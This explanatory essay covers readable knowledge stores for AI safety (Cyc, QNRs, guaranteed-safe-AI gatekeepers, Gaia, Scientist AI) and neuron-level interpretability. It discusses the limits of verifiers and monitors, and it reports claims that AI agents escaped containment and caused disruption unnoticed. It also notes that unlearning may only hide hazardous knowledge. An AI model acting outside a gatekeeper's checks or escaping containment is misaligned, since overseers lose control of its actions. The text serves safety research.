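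| Delphi-Hybrid | The rules, the separate judgments and the conflicts between them | How Delphi reached each of its judgments |
| Model with a public constitution | The principles | How it applies them to a particular request |

Edits to the Norm Bank or a constitution, like edits to COMET's triples, affect the model only after retraining. In Delphi-Hybrid, an editor can change a rule and recalculate the verdict immediately.

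## Proposals to build safe AI on knowledge people can read

Several researchers have proposed building whole AI systems that people could correct as directly as they can correct the rules in Delphi-Hybrid. They argue that if a system's beliefs are statements people can read, someone can find and correct a mistake or dangerous assumption before the system acts.

Suppose a household robot plans to dry a wet phone in the microwave because it believes that microwaves dry wet things safely. A reviewer who sees only the plan can stop it but doesn't learn what else the robot might put in the microwave. If the reviewer can also read the belief, deleting it prevents other plans that depend on it, such as drying damp boots with metal eyelets.

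For the substrate to be inspectable, people must be able to read and correct the belief, and the robot's plans must depend on it. The reviewer also has to find the belief in time, which is much harder among a million beliefs than among a hundred.

### Cyc as a partner for language models

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, list 16 abilities that a trustworthy AI system needs. The first is explanation. A user should be able to keep asking "why?" until the system reaches basic facts, each with a known source. In their example, a person sees their daughter take her first step, and Cyc has to work out whether the person is smiling. Its reasoning amounts to this:

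1. A daughter is one of a person's children, and people love their children, so this person loves her.
2. People who see an event know who did what, so the person knows that she took a step.
3. A first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. People are happy when they learn that someone they love has accomplished something significant, so the person is happy.
5. Happy people smile, so the person is smiling.

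The logic is sound, but most of the rules have exceptions, so Lenat and Marcus call the result a strong argument rather than a proof. If five rules each hold 95% of the time, independently, all five hold only 77% of the time. Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long, and if each step held 99% of the time, all of them would hold in only 37% of cases. The conclusion may still be true when one argument for it fails, and Cyc weighs arguments for and against. But an auditor who finds every step reasonable can't assume that the conclusion is reliable.

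Lenat and Marcus suggest five ways to combine Cyc with a language model:

- Cyc checks what the model writes and rejects false statements.
- Cyc generates millions or billions of commonsense statements for training future models.
- The model translates English into draft entries for Cyc.
- Cyc draws new conclusions from a conversation and passes them to the model.
- Cyc supplies explanations and sources for the model's conclusions.

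These uses differ in how much the model's answers would depend on the readable knowledge. A correction to Cyc would affect the first use immediately but would reach a model trained on Cyc's statements only after retraining. An explanation from Cyc might have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

Such an explanation can still be valuable if someone can test it. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, statistical analysis linked patients' mutations to their diseases, but many of the links were spurious. Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain each link, for example from a mutation through a protein to weak bones. Some chains also predicted other effects, such as slightly raised vitamin D, which the researchers could check in the patient records.

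Cycorp's staff wrote and checked Cyc's entries by hand, helped by software that flagged new entries that seemed to contradict old ones. When Cycorp tried larger teams, total output generally fell. Language models could write drafts, but GPT-3's first attempts needed a lot of correction. Lenat and Marcus gave it a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in Paris on a certain date, and its translation into Cyc's language had the date touching the object.

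Changes that made Cyc faster also made it harder to inspect. Its general program for proving conclusions was so slow that more than a million queries in a row timed out, and the team switched it off around 2013. Cyc now relies on over 1,100 specialised programs, some of which keep their own copies of knowledge in their own formats, so a correction has to be made in every copy. Cyc is also hard for outsiders to examine. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes it as closed and proprietary, and suggests this may be one reason few researchers outside Cycorp adopted its approach.

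### A store that machines write for each other

K. Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a store of knowledge in a language designed for machines. In *Language for Intelligent Machines*, Drexler (2021) argued that machines should learn by reading and also contribute to collective knowledge by writing down what is worth keeping. They would use quasilinguistic neural representations (QNRs), in which embeddings replace words and a graph replaces grammar. According to Drexler's longer report, *QNRs*, these representations would be more expressive than ordinary language and easier for computers to work with.

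In *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*, Drexler expects the store to include descriptions of the world and of human values. Opaque neural networks would still handle skills such as fluent conversation and look up broader knowledge in the store.

Knowledge in this design would be harder to read than a written collection, because embeddings are lists of numbers. People would have to read the store through a program that translates it into English, and a bad translation could hide a bad entry. A comment on *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research* also objected that Drexler had not discussed drift, in which an entry's meaning changes without anyone editing it because newer models use its embedding slightly differently from the models that wrote it.

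### Readable models that guard an unreadable system

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes putting the readable knowledge into a check on an AI system's actions, so the system itself doesn't have to be readable. The check has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* tries to prove that the actions meet the specification if the world model is right, or at least to put an upper limit on the probability that they don't.

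At a dam, for example, the world model would describe how rain and the sluice gates change the water level. The specification might limit the risk of a flood to one in a million a year, and the verifier would reject any plan it could not show to meet that limit. An engineer who found a mistake in the rainfall figures could correct it, and the correction would change which plans pass.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

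| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the system's training |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can read |
| 2 | Causal models learned by a machine, tested against models that people have written |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited, whoever wrote them |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they agree with the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world |

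Level 3 comes closest to the original hope. Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers, but people may not be able to write accurate enough models of the world economy or of human users. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write these models as programs that people can read.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put the idea into practice through Safeguarded AI, a programme that began in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. ARIA's call for proposals (2025) describes a "gatekeeper" that would use a formal world model and safety specifications to reduce the risks from other AI agents.

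In November 2025 the agency cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop specialised AI for this purpose. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general models were improving so quickly that Dalrymple expected them to gain many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), adds that an early international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme redirected £18 million to tools for writing and checking formal models and chose cybersecurity as the first application. It is due to finish at the end of 2027.

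### Models from many contributors, and from a machine

The Gaia Network would resemble Wikipedia, with causal models in place of articles. *Gaia Network an illustrated primer* describes how the models would share and update their estimates, and how the network would credit contributors for their influence on others. Organisations could use the network to plan, and it could act as a gatekeeper for AI systems.

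Suppose two groups estimate how much carbon a hectare of a crop stores. One finds 2 tonnes and the other 4, each with a standard error of 1. If the estimates are independent, combining them gives 3 tonnes with a standard error of 1/√2, or about 0.7. But if both groups relied on the same field trial, the smaller error is wrong because the network has counted the same evidence twice. The network therefore has to track where each estimate came from.

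*Gaia Network a practical incremental pathway to open agency* dates the design to 2018 and reports a working prototype. In the comments, a reader doubted that the network itself existed and asked what it would add to tools people could already build. Someone conceded in reply that joining would bring little or no benefit while the network had few models. This is a bigger obstacle than the one Open Mind Common Sense faced, because its volunteers could type a sentence in seconds, while a causal model takes expert work. In July 2025, ErUM-Data-Hub's *Gaia Lab* still listed a group that aimed to create a global network of world models.

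*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others, proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. To keep it from developing goals, developers would train it in a way that does not depend on the effects of its answers in the world, and they might restrict users to hypothetical questions. One planned use is to help researchers build more intelligent systems safely.

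In this approach a machine produces the theories. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an earlier version of Bengio's idea, in which a neural network estimates

P(*T* | *D*)

The system can use the probability of a theory *T* given the data *D* to consider several theories at once, which should make it less likely to be confidently wrong in a new situation. To keep the theories readable, the designers could favour those that a program can translate into ordinary language and back with very little error.

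| Proposal | Who writes the knowledge | Who checks it | What depends on it | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc with a language model | Cycorp's staff, perhaps with a model's help | Staff and software | The model's output, training or explanations | Cyc exists but is proprietary; the partnership is a proposal |
| QNR store | Mainly neural networks | Not settled | Knowledge that other networks look up | A research direction |
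| Guaranteed safe AI | Engineers or language models | Experts check the assumptions, a verifier checks the proof | Whether an action may go ahead | ARIA is funding tools and first applications |
| Gaia Network | Researchers and organisations | Contributors, using data and other models | Users' decisions, possibly an AI gatekeeper | A reported prototype |
| Scientist AI | A trained model | People, if they can read the theories | The system's answers | A research plan, published in 2025 |

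### Gaps in the store

Every collection of knowledge is missing something. Lenat and Marcus accept that Cyc is often not deep or broad enough, even though it can infer trillions of statements that nobody typed in. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model needs only as much detail as its specification requires, and that it should include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step. A plan of *n* steps that is safe according to the model is then safe in reality with a probability of at least

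(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.001, that is 90% for a plan of 100 steps but only 37% for one of 1,000 steps. The formula is useful when engineers can measure ε, but much less useful for an everyday fact that nobody thought to include, because engineers have no record of how often such gaps matter.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring a plan to be safe in every case. This avoids predicting anyone's behaviour, but it could rule out almost everything the system might do. For example, no one can prove that a delivery robot will never hit anyone if people might throw themselves under its wheels.

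They also argue that any method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model simply makes them explicit. This is a good reason to prefer a written model to an unwritten one, but it doesn't show that a written model of everyday life can be accurate enough to support a guarantee.

### Readers who misunderstand or run out of time

People can also read the same statement differently, as Singh noted about the word "vacation". A chatbot that must never give harmful advice needs a definition of harm, and people disagree about borderline cases. Cyc reduces this problem by using contexts, though someone has to choose the right one. For example, Cyc can name several Jedi in the context of *Star Wars* but none in the real world.

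Translating theories into English and back, as in Bengio's approach, would detect some misunderstandings but not all. Suppose a machine's theory uses a symbol that means "has caused no recorded injuries". If the program always translates this symbol as "safe" and translates "safe" back into the same symbol, the test will detect no error. But a person who reads "this toy is safe" will believe something the theory doesn't imply, since the toy may be so new that nobody has played with it.

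The number of entries is a more practical obstacle. If Cyc has about 30 million and a reviewer spends a minute on each, reading them all would take 500,000 hours, or 250 years of full-time work. At that rate, Wikidata's 1.65 billion statements would take nearly 14,000 years.

Checking a random sample takes much less work than checking every entry. If reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen entries and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of all entries are wrong. But in a collection of 30 million, that could still mean almost 30,000 mistakes, and a single one may be enough to cause an accident.

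Reviewers can also read only the entries behind an important decision, all of which Cyc lists. This is probably the best use of their time. It can reveal a false statement that the system used, but not an exception that nobody entered.

### Systems that bypass the store, and stores that are wrong

A capable model may reach its conclusions without using the readable knowledge attached to it. MHGRN, for example, kept nearly all of its accuracy on one test with a scrambled graph. A gatekeeper largely avoids this problem because the verifier must approve a plan before it can go ahead, however the AI system arrived at it.

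The gatekeeper must then control every way the system can act. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) mentions reports from that summer that groups of AI agents at leading companies had escaped containment and caused disruption on the internet, often without the companies noticing. A proof about the plans a system submits doesn't cover actions it takes elsewhere. The world model must also cover every effect that matters for safety, or an approved plan could cause harm that the verifier didn't check for.

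Even when a system depends on its knowledge base, that knowledge base may contain widely accepted errors. Wikidata can contain vandalism and contradictions, and Delphi's training data could repeat a prejudice that many workers shared. Gaia is meant to connect models to data, so that evidence can correct what most people believe. This works better for questions about soil carbon than for questions such as whether a joke is rude, where people's opinions are part of the answer.

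Lenat and Marcus don't expect universal agreement on ethics. They propose different principles for different contexts, but would always require that everyone affected be able to read the principles in force. Someone harmed by a bad principle could then at least identify it, though being able to read it wouldn't let them change it.

### What a proof checker can and cannot replace

AI has greatly reduced the effort that formal work takes. A proof checker is a small program that confirms whether each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so people can rely on a checked proof without reading it or trusting the AI system that wrote it. Ammann's plan for Safeguarded AI includes a database that many AI agents could work on at once, and that could accept entries only if they came with valid proofs. Wikidata's volunteers have no comparable way to decide whether a statement is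 true.

The work that remains for people is to decide what the AI system should prove. Suppose a programmer wants a function that returns the larger of two numbers, *a* and *b*, and writes this specification:

result ≥ *a* and result ≥ *b*

An AI system could supply a function that returns |*a*| + |*b*|, along with a correct proof that the function meets the specification. For 3 and 5, it returns 8. The programmer forgot to require that the result be one of the two numbers, and the checker cannot detect this omission. Ammann therefore expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions, and the programme is funding tools that would help people audit them by pointing out unusual cases and hidden assumptions.

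Common sense consists largely of such assumptions. A proof checker can confirm that "the person is smiling" follows from Cyc's rules about parents and happiness, but it can't confirm that happy people smile. That rule has exceptions, and checking it requires observing people or asking them. The Pennsylvania survey found that people often disagree.

Physics can't fill this gap either. Proving that a world model agrees with physical laws would take an enormous amount of computation. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of those laws would not be enough to show that a molecule is poisonous, because that also depends on facts about human cells. A parent's smile must also depend on facts that physical laws alone don't supply.

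AI has therefore reduced the cost of writing commonsense knowledge far more than the cost of checking it. GPT-3 wrote the triples of ATOMIC-10x very cheaply, but the researchers still needed thousands of human judgments to filter them. Dalrymple's first suggested test case for ARIA's new tools was a firewall, software that controls network traffic. Engineers can specify much of what a firewall should do, but nobody has a complete specification of sensible behavior in a kitchen.

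### Reading the network instead

Interpretability research takes a different approach and tries to read a neural network's knowledge directly from its weights and activity. A network's answers depend on its weights, so the second condition for an inspectable substrate is already met. The difficulty is making the weights readable.

Much of this work concerns neurons, the units in a network that respond to patterns in its input. Researchers had found neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous, in an image model, reacted to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons to save space. Many researchers therefore stopped reading neurons directly and trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

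In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that this explanation was mostly wrong. Cammarata thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Other neurons broaden step by step. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which looks unrelated to "iy" if you haven't watched the neuron develop.

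Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023 a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He warns that the 90% figure is rough, because it depends on how much weak activity one counts and what one considers a single job.

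Other researchers have found support for reading neurons directly:

- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's own neurons can describe its computations with as few parts as sparse autoencoders need.
- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, kept about 8% of the relevant neurons active at a time in one model. Its prediction error rose by only 2.9%.
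- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

Larger models are still more work to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in error. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to stay within that limit fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number needed for each piece of text rose about twentyfold. According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), nobody outside the AI companies knows whether the methods work on models whose designs are secret.

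Critics also doubt how much labelled neurons explain. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. That figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because someone can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they produce an answer together.

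Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in a Llama model that raises the probability of the word "John", both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper. "Adds John" is a readable label for the neuron, but it isn't a belief about either of them. The belief depends on how this neuron works with many others. Shone and Dunlap also found that the neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent related concepts, so a reader has meaningful parts to start from.

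Such readings also need careful testing. In 2009 neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found activity that seemed to reflect the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several interpretability methods, including some that intervene in the network, can likewise produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A good explanation should therefore predict the trained network's behavior better than an alternative explanation does, and the method should find nothing similar in an untrained network.

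### Correcting a fact in a graph and in a network

Interpretability has made more progress on reading what a neural network knows than on correcting it. In Wikidata, an editor can change one statement without altering the others, and undo the change if it was a mistake. Shone and Dunlap found that making a neural network get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons may also have other uses. For example, weakening the "John" neuron to change an answer about the Gospel could affect an answer about the password program.

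Removing knowledge is also hard to verify. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined open models that had gone through "unlearning", training meant to make them forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A model can therefore pass a test of forgetting while the facts remain in its weights, and a different prompt or further training might bring them back. Deleting a statement from a knowledge graph does remove it from that graph, although copies may survive elsewhere.

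Removing prejudice has also had wider side effects in a neural network than in a knowledge graph. Deleting offensive definitions from the ConceptNet graph did no measurable harm. The neural network COMeT produced fewer valid statements after Mehrabi and colleagues removed suspect triples from its training data and retrained it, though their filter was also cruder.

Editing a graph also has side effects when a fact appears in several places. If a country moves its capital, an editor may update the country's page but not the old city's, which still lists it as the capital. A system that infers one statement from the other avoids this inconsistency, but it also spreads mistaken corrections as quickly as good ones.

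### Citation, checking and audit

Citation is the simplest use of readable knowledge that doesn't need a full substrate. Lenat and Marcus mention a doctor who asked ChatGPT for the source of an unexpected answer. It gave a real journal and the surnames of real authors, but the article did not exist. If a system can cite only entries in a database, it can't invent a source, and the reader can open the entry and judge whether it supports the answer. This helps even if the system could already answer from its weights.

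A second use is to check a model's answers against stored knowledge before anyone relies on them. Lenat and Marcus hoped that language models and logical systems could catch each other's mistakes, since they fail in different ways. The benefit depends on whether the stored knowledge covers the question. In the *CommonWhy* test, checking GPT-5.1's answers against Wikidata made little difference to its accuracy, probably because Wikidata lacks the commonsense rules that connect its facts.

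Auditors can also use a knowledge base as a source of test questions. Before a model's release, they could turn ATOMIC's triples into questions, put them to the model and have people examine only the answers that differ from the entries. Some differences would come from faults in the model and others from faults in ATOMIC. The model never has to read the graph, so it can't bypass the graph. Methods that examine a model's neurons can cover behaviour that the questions miss. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, such methods helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training.

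Checks can continue after a system is in use. Ammann's plan includes software that compares new observations with the world model and warns people when the two don't match. At the dam, an alarm could sound if the water rose faster than the model predicted, even if every plan for the gates had passed the verifier. Engineers could then look for the wrong assumption, perhaps an old rainfall figure, while there was still time to open the gates.
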